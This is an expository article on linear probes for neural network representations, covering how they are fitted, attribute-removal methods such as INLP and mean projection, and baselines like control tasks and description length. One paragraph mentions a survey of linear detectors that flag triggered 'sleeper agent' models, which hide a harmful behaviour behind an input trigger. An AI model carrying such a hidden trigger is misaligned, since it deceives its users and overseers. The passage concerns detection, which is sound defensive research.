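# Linear Probes as Measures of Encoded Attributes, and When Removal Based on Them Fails

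## What a probe is and how it is used to remove an attribute

When a language model reads a sentence, each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every word from the vectors of the layer below, and the model makes its prediction from the last layer's vectors. A vector of a neural network's internal activations is called a representation. Training, rather than a designer, determines what its entries stand for, so researchers can't simply look up whether it carries an attribute of the input, such as a word's part of speech, the presence of a negation or the gender of the author. Instead, they usually train a second, much smaller classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the representation. A linear probe predicts from a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

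Researchers first used probes to test whether a network encodes an attribute, concluding that it does if the probe predicts the attribute well. Later, they also used probes to try to remove attributes. A linear probe defines a direction in the space of representations, and deleting that direction from every vector makes the probe fail. Whether this also removes the attribute depends on what the probe's accuracy measured.

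### Fitting a probe

The ingredients are a trained network, a set of inputs and an attribute label for each input. The researcher runs the inputs through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and saves the vector h that one chosen layer computes for each of them. On some of these vectors the researcher fits a logistic regression,

p(z = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where z is the label (0 or 1), w is a vector of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The fit picks the w and b under which the observed labels are most probable. The probe then classifies vectors that played no part in the fit, and the share it gets right is its accuracy. For an attribute with more than two values, w becomes a matrix W with one row per value and the formula becomes softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities.

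The probe classifies each example by whether h lies far enough along w to pass a threshold. Changing h in a direction perpendicular to w has no effect on the result. The removal methods below all use this fact.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. The data had equal numbers of men and women, and encoding gender would not obviously help with the task. They then kept the part of the network that turns a tweet into a vector (the encoder) and trained a new classifier to predict the author's gender from those vectors. Its accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. A network trained directly to predict gender from the same kind of tweets reached 67.7%, so the classifier using vectors from the unrelated task achieved more than half of that network's gain over chance.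 The classifier had one hidden layer, so it was not linear. A linear probe would follow the same steps but use logistic regression instead.

### Where the practice comes from

Classifiers on top of word vectors go back at least to 2015, but the name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's paper on image recognition, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and required that no training signal flow from the probe back into the network, so that measuring would not change it. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, their probes' error fell almost continuously with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured.

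They pointed out that this result is puzzling, because the probes improved with depth even though each layer computes its output only from the layer before and so cannot contain more information about the image. The explanation is that a linear classifier can extract the information more easily from deeper layers. A linear probe therefore measures how easily a linear classifier can extract an attribute, and a low score on an early layer is no evidence that the attribute is missing there.

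Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, applied the idea to sentence vectors, testing for sentence length, the words present and their order. Their premise was that if one cannot train a classifier to predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode the property, or at least not in a usable way. Many later studies also inferred that a property was encoded if a probe predicted it well. Belinkov (2021) surveyed the field in *Probing Classifiers* and found that researchers took good scores as evidence of a representation's "quality", of the "readability" or "extractability" of information, and sometimes of how the network does its job, often without defining these terms. He also noted that the network's training ends before the probe's begins, so the probe's score by itself does not show whether the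 network uses what the probe found.

### Three questions that one number cannot answer

Researchers have used probe accuracy to answer three different questions: whether a classifier can predict the attribute from the representation, whether the representation contains features that derive from the attribute, and whether the model uses those features for its own task.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, define attribute-derived features (their term is "concept-causal") as the entries of a representation that would change if the attribute were changed and the input changed accordingly. An entry that is merely correlated with the attribute across examples does not qualify.

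A representation can predict an attribute without containing a feature that encodes it. Adi and colleagues tested several sentence vectors, including the average of a sentence's word vectors. This average doesn't depend on word order, so "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same one. Yet a classifier given the average and the vectors of two words from the sentence could tell which word came first 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It could do this because some words usually come before others in English. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points when Adi and colleagues gave the classifier just the two word vectors, and it fell to chance when they shuffled the words of each sentence. Those 3 points came from the average, which helped to predict word order even though it doesn't depend on it.

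A linear probe can also fail when the attribute is still there. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) selected words that lean strongly male or female from GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors with one fixed vector per word. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds of their removal method, described below, a linear classifier reached only 49.3% accuracy, but a small nonlinear network trained on the same edited vectors still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The 85.0% shows only that the vectors still predict gender, since a stronger classifier can use correlated features just as a weak one can. Even so, the result shows that a linear probe's failure is not enough to conclude that an attribute is absent.

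Finding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. A linear probe on the vectors that feed BERT's word-prediction step could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always giving the more common answer. After this information was removed from the vectors, BERT's word-prediction accuracy went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Removing an equal number of random directions instead lowered it to 93.75%, so phrase beginnings seem to have mattered less to the prediction than random directions did. This result covers only the model's last step, and an earlier layer may well have used the information already. BERT could also see the word it had to predict in this test. When the word was hidden, removing the information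 lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.71% to 56.89%.

For some purposes, it is enough that a probe can predict the attribute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes linear detectors for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off. The detectors score the model's activations along a single direction, and they rank triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. Such a detector can serve as an alarm whether or not the model uses that direction. The survey also lists it as a misuse of probing to infer from high accuracy that a model uses an attribute, or from low accuracy that the model does not encode it.

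Removing an attribute by deleting what a probe finds requires the stricter assumption that the probe found the attribute-derived features, and not something correlated with them.

### Three ways to remove an attribute

Kumar and colleagues say that a removal method should remove the features derived from the attribute and leave intact those that serve the main task (the prediction the network is meant to make). They add that in practice some trace of the attribute is tolerable, but damage to the main-task features is much less so. None of the procedures below can check this directly, because nobody knows in advance which features come from the attribute and which serve the main task, so each relies on a proxy.

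**Iterative null-space projection (INLP)**, developed by Ravfogel and colleagues, works on vectors from an already trained network. For an attribute with two values, it runs as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier, with weight vector w, to predict the attribute.
2. Build the matrix P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖², where I is the identity matrix, and replace every vector h with Ph.
3. Train a fresh classifier on the new vectors, and project out its direction in the same way.
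4. Stop when a fresh classifier does no better than always guessing the commonest label.

Multiplying h by P subtracts the part of h that lies along w. If w = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1), then w·h = 4 and ‖w‖² = 2, so the projection subtracts 2 × (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1), whose product with w is zero. The product is zero for every h, since w·Ph = w·h − w·h = 0, so the old classifier gives all examples the same score. No other projection onto the vectors whose product with w is zero moves the data less.

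One round is rarely enough because several directions usually carry part of the signal. Each round trains a new classifier to find another direction, and removes one dimension when the attribute has two values. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the latest classifier scored within one point of always guessing the majority class on development data. Ravfogel and colleagues used a fixed 35 rounds for the GloVe vectors. To make a deep classifier ignore the attribute, they apply the projection just before its last layer, freeze everything else and retrain that layer on the edited vectors.

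INLP succeeds when no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than guessing the majority class, which Ravfogel and colleagues call linear guarding. They note that this is a property of a dataset as a whole. Gender might be unrecoverable across a full set of biographies but still recoverable among the nurses. In their fair classification experiments, they therefore trained each round's classifier on members of a single, randomly chosen main-task class.

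**Adversarial removal.** Here the removal happens while the network learns. In the version of Elazar and Goldberg there are three parts: an encoder enc that turns the text x into a vector, a main classifier c that predicts the main-task label y from it, and an adversary adv that predicts the attribute z from the same vector. With L for the prediction loss, training pursues two aims at once:

- the adversary minimises L(adv(enc(x)), z);
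- the encoder and main classifier minimise L(c(enc(x)), y) − L(adv(enc(x)), z).

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls both when the main task goes well and when the adversary does badly, so training pushes the encoder towards vectors that help the main task and hinder the adversary. In practice, a gradient-reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes vectors forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, where λ sets how strongly the encoder is trained against the adversary.

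Training appears to have succeeded when the adversary's accuracy is at chance and the main classifier still performs well. The target is chance rather than zero because, if the adversary were always wrong about a two-valued attribute, flipping its answers would recover the attribute perfectly. But the adversary's accuracy describes only the one classifier that the encoder was trained to defeat, so Elazar and Goldberg did not rely on it. After training, they fitted a separate "attacker" to the finished vectors.

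**Mean projection.** *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) uses the same projection without training a probe. It averages the vectors of each class to get μ⁺ and μ⁻, sets w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and applies the matrix P above with this w. Since the projection sends w to zero, the two class means coincide afterwards. An attribute with n values takes n − 1 projections.

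Their case against INLP turns on where its direction comes from. The classifier inside INLP was a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the two classes. The points near that gap fix its direction, and those deep inside each class may have no influence on it at all. Removing the direction can then leave most of the two clouds of points about as far apart as before, which is why further rounds are necessary. A mean takes in every point. The price is that a few outliers can drag it off, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues concede that there are datasets on which their method does poorly. (They also propose a variant built on a multidimensional median, with better guarantees, that is too expensive to compute for vectors of the usual length.)

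Mean projection makes the class means equal, which is the sign of success here, and it needs no training. Tests with linear classifiers then confirmed that the attribute was no longer linearly separable. In the paper's experiments on the GloVe gender data, one mean projection achieved what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. A nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6% afterwards, so mean projection, like INLP, can leave nonlinear information about the attribute in place. LEACE, a later closed-form method, also equalises the class means but changes the representation as little as possible.

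### Why anyone wants an attribute gone

Fairness is the most common reason for removing an attribute. Elazar and Goldberg consider systems that help decide on credit, insurance or hiring. Leaving gender out of the application form does not help much if the system reads the applicant's prose, because the prose reveals gender and the network may detect it. For fairness, the final decision should not depend on the attribute. If a linear layer makes that decision, preventing linear classifiers from recovering the attribute at least addresses the right kind of classifier.

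Removal has to meet a stricter standard when the goal is privacy. Ravfogel and colleagues mention earlier work that removes from a classifier's input any information the classifier does not need, so that the input does not reveal personal details. But anyone who obtains the vectors can train any kind of classifier on them, so 85.0% accuracy for a small nonlinear network would count as a failure by this standard.

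An attribute may also be worth removing because it correlates with the label in the training data but not in the world. Kumar and colleagues use MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs on which models learn to judge, among other things, whether the second sentence contradicts the first. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are unusually common in the contradicting pairs, so a model can score well by spotting them, but it will then misjudge pairs that contain "never" without a contradiction. Removing negation from the representation should prevent this error. However, imprecise removal does the most harm in such cases, because the same correlation makes the attribute hard to distinguish from the features the main task needs.

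Finally, removal can serve as an experiment, as in the BERT case above. In what Elazar and colleagues call amnesic probing, researchers delete an attribute and treat the change in the model's behaviour as evidence of whether the model was using it. This inference is valid only if the deletion removed the attribute and nothing else, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues recommend a single mean projection rather than INLP's many rounds in such studies.

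## Comparing probe accuracy with baselines

A probe that gives 97% of English words the right part-of-speech tag (noun, verb and so on) is weak evidence on its own that the representation encodes parts of speech, because most English words nearly always have the same tag. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, gave each word in newspaper sentences its most frequent tag in the training data, ignoring the sentence around it, and got 89.9% right. If the vector identifies the word, a probe can likewise learn the word's usual tag from its own training labels, and its accuracy then reflects what the probe learned as well as what the network learned. Interpreting the 97% therefore requires knowing what the same probe would have scored without what the network had learned.

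### Untrained encoders

Zhang and Bowman trained several LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word, on tasks such as translation and predicting the next word. They left another untrained, with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. They then fitted a classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to each network's vectors.

When trained on all the labelled data, the classifier tagged 93.8% of words correctly from the untrained network's vectors and 97.0% from the best language model's. Some trained networks gave lower accuracy than untrained networks with random weights. Accuracy was 70.2% using the second layer of a network trained to reproduce its input sentence, and 90.5% using the same layer of an untrained network.

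When Zhang and Bowman gave the classifier only 1% of the labels, the best language model still reached 94.8%, but the layer of the untrained network that had given 93.8% fell to 74.5%. The most-frequent-tag rule achieved 81.8% with the same labels. They suspected that, given enough labels, the classifier memorises which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tag. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from a single word's vector, and the untrained network did better than every trained one. Its vectors preserve information about the surrounding words well, and a classifier with plenty of labels can use that information to predict tags. The trained networks preserve less of it and still give better tags, so they must have learned something about syntax.

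The gap in probe accuracy between trained and untrained networks is more informative than raw accuracy, but it depends on the amount of labeled data. The gap was 3.2 points with all the labels and 20.3 points with 1% of them, and the method does not determine which amount is right.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the network the same and changed the labels to create a control task for part-of-speech tagging.

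1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same kind on these labels and measure its accuracy on new sentences.

The random tags have nothing to do with language, so the network cannot have learned them. A probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The highest possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang define

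selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

Control-task selectivity is high when a probe does well on the real task but is bad at memorising randomly assigned labels. "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
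| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its extra accuracy on the real tags could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual way to restrain probes, did not reliably reduce memorisation. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did reduce it, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Linear probes also memorise, since the ordinary one got 71.2% of the random tags right.

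The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang guess that the MLP combined separate signs of a proper noun and a plural into a category that the representation itself did not mark.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM that received the same word vectors. Selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that training added more to the second layer than the 0.3-point difference in accuracy would indicate. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to recognise from the second layer, so a probe that does well there has to rely on something the network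 learned.

But selectivity does not settle which probe to use. In another experiment, the probe had to find each word's grammatical head, the word it depends on. In the control task, each distinct word always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. An MLP found 92.3% of the real heads with a selectivity of −0.7, while a simpler bilinear probe (one that scores pairs of words by multiplying their vectors through a matrix) found 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. Hewitt and Liang accept that one might prefer the MLP here, because the simpler probe seems unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

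### When the two baselines disagree

Selectivity assumes that accuracy on the control task is due to the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case where this assumption fails. They used the language model GPT-2 as its own probe. They appended the word in question to the sentence, kept the model's weights fixed, and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors placed before the text. They then took the model's prediction for the next symbol as the tag. They compared this method with ordinary probes on both the pretrained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

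| Probe | Real tags, pretrained (%) | Control tags, pretrained (%) | Selectivity, pretrained | Real tags, random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity but the best by the random-network comparison. On a random network, it barely beats the 12.58% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself.

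Li and colleagues traced the conflict to the control task. Control accuracy fell for all three methods on the random GPT-2, to 7.66% for prompting, 45.71% for the MLP and 35.76% for logistic regression. If the control task measured only the probe's ability to memorise, changing the network should have made no difference. Pretraining evidently made it easier to recognise words from GPT-2's vectors, so low selectivity doesn't necessarily mean the probe is poor.

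Hewitt and Liang's experiments showed the opposite effect. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe a control score of 75.7% on the untrained LSTM, compared with 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Random weights thus made words easier to recognise in the LSTM but harder in the other architecture, and neither baseline isolates the probe's own contribution. The 13.14% is not clear evidence for prompting either, because Li and colleagues could not explain why prompting failed on the random network. One possibility they raise is that the noise in random weights prevents the prefix from learning anything, even if it could learn a lot on another network.

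### The data-processing argument

Both baselines presuppose a difference between extracting an attribute and learning to predict it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, deny that there is one. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information. Let X be the input sentence, R its representation and Z the attribute. The entropy H(Z) is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing anything, and H(Z | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the representation. Then

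I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

is the information that the representation carries about the attribute. A probe q assigns a probability to each label, and its average loss H_q(Z | R), the mean of −log q(z | r), is never smaller than H(Z | R). Therefore

I(Z; R) ≥ H(Z) − H_q(Z | R),

and the two sides come closer as the probe's probabilities approach the true ones. On this view one should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a weaker one only gives a worse estimate. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning which category each word belongs to is part of knowing a language.

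However, their definition has an awkward consequence. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that computing on data cannot add information about anything else. The representation is a function of the sentence, R = enc(X), so I(Z; R) ≤ I(Z; X). Now suppose that the encoder never gives two sentences the same vectors. Then one can in principle recover the sentence from them, X = enc⁻¹(R), and the theorem applies in reverse, so I(Z; X) ≤ I(Z; R). Together these give

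I(Z; R) = I(Z; X).

The assumption that BERT gives different sentences different vectors is mild if one ignores numerical rounding, because there are only countably many sentences and the space of vectors is continuous. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentences themselves, as do the vectors of any untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. A perfect probe would measure how far a sentence determines its tags, which depends on the language and not on the encoder.

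The same argument applies to removal. Projecting out a direction, as INLP and mean projection do, loses no information in this sense as long as different texts still have different vectors. An unlimited classifier could identify the text from its edited vector and then predict the author's gender as well as the text itself allows.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that real probes are limited. They estimated how much more information about parts of speech a multilingual BERT's vectors contain than those of fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. In principle the difference cannot be negative, because BERT's vector determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. For each estimate they trained 50 deep networks and kept the best, but the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty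 about the tags. With limited training data, the probes extracted the information less well from BERT's vectors. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that ease of extraction is the quantity researchers should define and measure.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), supplies one such definition. It starts from a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use, such as all linear classifiers. In the notation above,

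H_V(Z | R) = the lowest expected value of −log f[R](Z) over all f in V,

H_V(Z | ∅) = the same, when f does not receive R,

I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z | ∅) − H_V(Z | R).

I_V measures how much seeing the representation improves the best prediction available within V. It is never negative, because V must contain predictors that ignore their input. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, I_V is the improvement of an ideally fitted linear probe over predictions based only on how common each label is.

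The data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which carries the same Shannon information as its plain text. Somebody who cannot break the code learns nothing from the encrypted version, so decryption creates usable information. A network's layers can also create it, which is how Alain and Bengio's linear probes could improve with depth.

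Conversely, a representation that encodes an attribute in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information about it but little that a linear predictor can use, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out. The GloVe vectors after INLP seem to be an example, since a nonlinear network could still recover gender from them when a linear classifier could not. Linear guardedness, the aim of linear removal methods, means that the linearly usable information is zero when one measures loss in this way.

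Restricting the probe is thus a legitimate part of the question, contrary to what Pimentel and colleagues' first argument implies. It also makes the answer easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of examples, and it is looser for richer sets of predictors. However, every result holds only relative to V, so a researcher needs a reason for choosing a particular V.

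### Description length

Usable information depends on the best predictor in V, regardless of how many labels are needed to find it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also account for the effort of finding a predictor. Suppose a sender has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver has only the vectors. Their measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. If both already had a probe p, this would take −Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | hᵢ) bits, which is the probe's ordinary loss. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the sender must convey it too, and can do so in two ways.

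The variational code sends the probe's weights explicitly:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ log₂ p_θ(zᵢ | hᵢ).

Here α is a distribution over the weights θ that the sender and receiver agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The divergence KL(β ‖ α) is the code length needed to send the probe. Weights that need little precision add little to this length, so a simple rule takes less code to send.

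The online code never sends the weights. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without any probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end:

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors),

where θᵢ are the weights after training on the first i blocks. The code is short if the probe predicts well after few examples.

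Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo, using a large MLP with two hidden layers. The code lengths below are for the variational code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Code length, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 1, the accuracies differed by 5.6 points, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to encode as the real ones. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (a selectivity of −2.6). This makes sense because a word without its context fully determines its random tag but not always its real one. The real tags still had the shorter code because their regularities were easier to learn. The online code gave the same ordering at all three layers.

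This also explains why the earlier remedies worked. Zhang and Bowman cut the training data, which approximates the online code. Hewitt and Liang used smaller hidden layers, which limit the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the variational code counts those bits. Voita and Titov report that code lengths stayed stable across ten probe settings while accuracy varied, so researchers don't need to search for the right setting. Description-length probes are still used, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

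### Controls for a suspected shortcut

Hewitt and Liang's control task addresses word memorisation, the obvious shortcut in tagging. Other attributes need other controls. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied two language models that write out reasoning steps before answering, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took the vector at each step and inserted it into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. They trained linear probes to predict this label on 25 tasks and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering vector above a random failed one (0.5 is chance). The probes averaged 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen.

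These scores could be misleading, because vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe that merely detected a vector's position would beat chance. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained control probes on two sets of altered labels:

- The origin control gives all vectors at the same position one random label, so a probe can learn it only by recognising positions. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of these control probes by 0.221 on average for LLaMA and 0.197 for Qwen.
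- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position. Every position keeps its success rate, and nothing else remains to predict. Here the average selectivity was 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, although it was only 0.042 for Qwen on one causal-judgement task. These values are differences in AUROC, so they aren't comparable with Hewitt and Liang's percentage points.

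The controls make it unlikely that position explains the results, but they cover only position. If insertions succeed more often on some questions than on others, a probe could score well by recognising those questions. Neither control would reveal this, since both also break the link between the labels and the questions.

### Correlated features that are really there

A baseline can show that a probe learned the task from its training labels, but not that it relies on a different feature that the network learned and that correlates with the attribute. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that relies on word identity, which is also in the representation. The paper proposes predicting the representation from a list of known features and measuring how much worse the prediction becomes when one is left out. This separates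 grammatical category from word identity, but it can only account for correlates that the researcher included.

A linear probe for negation on MultiNLI could pass all of these tests by reading a different feature. Suppose that negation occurs mostly in contradicting pairs in the probe's training data, and that the network encodes contradiction but not negation. The probe could then predict negation from the contradiction feature. It would beat a probe on an untrained network, which has no such feature. Its selectivity could be high, because random labels do not correlate with contradiction. The linearly usable information about negation would be well above zero, and the code for the negation labels would be short. These results would correctly show that the representation predicts negation, but deleting the probe's direction would damage the contradiction feature, which the main task needs.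 Finding out which feature the probe reads requires examples where negation occurs without contradiction, or contradiction without negation.

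## Datasets built to separate the attribute from its correlates

Researchers can separate an attribute from its correlates by controlling which labels coincide in the data used to train the network or fit the probe. They then know what the network had to learn, or which labels the probe could have confused, so they can tell when the probe's accuracy is misleading. Such experiments have found probes that detect attributes the model doesn't need, probes that seem to detect attributes the model doesn't encode, and probes that miss attributes it does encode.

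### Attributes the model has no use for

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on versions of MultiNLI in which one grammatical property never varied. One version kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, another only those with singular subjects, and a third only those with singular direct objects. If every sentence is in the past tense, tense cannot help distinguish a contradiction from an entailment, so a network cannot lower its training error by representing it. For comparison, they trained the same networks on ordinary MultiNLI samples of equal size, in which the property varied.

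They then trained a nonlinear probe, with one hidden layer of 200 units, to predict the property from the vectors of new sentences split evenly between the two classes. The words that carried the property in the probe's training sentences did not appear in its test sentences, which ruled out the memorisation that control tasks measure. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in per cent, for an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its vectors.

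| Property | GloVe start, property varied | GloVe start, property constant | Random start, property varied | Random start, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 | 63.75 | 63.07 |
| Subject number | 79.53 | 78.81 | 68.50 | 69.12 |
| Object number | 76.11 | 75.48 | 63.89 | 63.77 |

Holding the property constant in training had little effect on probe accuracy. The largest drop across four networks and three properties was 2.6 points. On test pairs where the property was constant, the networks trained this way also beat the comparison networks on the main task in 11 of 12 cases. So a probe can predict tense with over 80% accuracy from a network even when tense was no help in the task it was trained on.

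Much of this accuracy came from the networks' initial GloVe vectors, since starting with random vectors instead lowered accuracy for tense by about 20 points. The probes still beat chance, and their accuracy again hardly depended on whether the property had varied. This comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining 63% came from training on the main task, because an untrained network can also preserve much of the information in its input.

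Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences automatically, and their tense labels agreed with those of the standard probing benchmark only 89.37% of the time, so the "past tense" set probably contained some sentences in other tenses. Their second experiment avoids this problem because they generated the data themselves. Each example was a pair of strings made of the letters a and b, and the task was to decide whether both strings began with the same letter. In half of the strings, they inserted a c at a random position after the first letter, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. A probe on the trained network's vectors could still tell whether a string contained a c, with accuracy well above chance. When they made the vectors smaller, main-task accuracy held steady but the probe's accuracy fell. A network with more capacity than its task needs may therefore keep information that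 the task does not require.

Ravichander and colleagues point out that an attribute the model does not need can still matter to someone who reuses the vectors for another purpose. They also suggest that a probe's failure may be more informative than its success, but Jayabahu's experiments, described below, show that a failure can also mislead.

### High accuracy without the attribute

In an appendix experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained a network that should not encode negation and then probed it for negation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to recognise contradictions, using only MultiNLI pairs without negation words. They then fitted probes on data in which they varied the label agreement κ, the share of examples on which the main-task label and the attribute label match. Here κ counts the pairs that have both a contradiction and a negation word, or neither.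 They set it by changing how many examples of each combination they included:

κ = matching examples / (matching + non-matching examples).

At κ = 0.5, knowing whether a pair is a contradiction does not help to predict negation, and at κ = 1 it fully determines the answer. A probe that used a perfect contradiction feature to predict negation for exactly the contradictions would have accuracy κ, so at κ = 0.8 it would score 80% even if the representation did not encode negation at all.

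At κ = 0.5 the probe scored about 50%, which correctly showed that it could not find negation, and its accuracy rose with κ. The network was trained in the same way throughout, so the changed mix of probing examples must have caused the increase. The same happened with generated sentences, where the main task was to detect number words such as "fifteen" and the attribute was sentence length. When the representation did contain the attribute, the probe scored about 94.5% at κ = 0.5, and correlation raised this further. A researcher who measured only at high κ would therefore overestimate how well the representation encodes the attribute, whether or not the attribute is present.

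Kumar and colleagues and Ravichander and colleagues both trained networks on data in which an attribute was constant, then probed for that attribute on data without a helpful correlation. Kumar and colleagues' probe for negation scored about 50%, while Ravichander and colleagues' probe for tense scored 82.79%. Keeping an attribute constant in the training data therefore does not guarantee that the representation lacks it. The two studies differ in network, attribute and type of probe, and neither tested which difference matters. The negation score at κ = 0.5 is better evidence that the representation lacked negation than the fact that negation was constant in training, although a linear probe at chance cannot rule out that negation was encoded nonlinearly.

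Outside such experiments, researchers rarely know every correlate, but they can test a probe on data where the correlations are likely to differ. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, did this for language proficiency. They used 6,049 texts by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages, each graded on the European CEFR scale from beginner (A1) to near-native (C2). They used seven models to turn the texts into vectors, then fitted three kinds of linear probe and two kinds of probe with a hidden layer to predict the grade.

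A probe trained on these collections can use many shortcuts. In the Italian collection, 775 of 806 texts are graded A2 or B1, so a probe that recognises Italian can usually guess within one grade. In one of the English collections, 373 of 488 texts are graded B2 or higher. Essay topic also often correlates with level, because examiners set different tasks for different levels.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan first tested the probes on a random fifth of the pooled texts, where the shortcuts still work. They then held out each of the nine collections in turn, fitting the probes on the other eight and testing on the one left out. They scored the predictions with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human grades and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises each wrong grade by the square of its distance from the right one. This measure is unrelated to the label agreement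 κ. As a baseline, they predicted the grade from essay length, average sentence length and average word length alone.

| Test texts | Probes, average | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same collections | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
| From a collection left out | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

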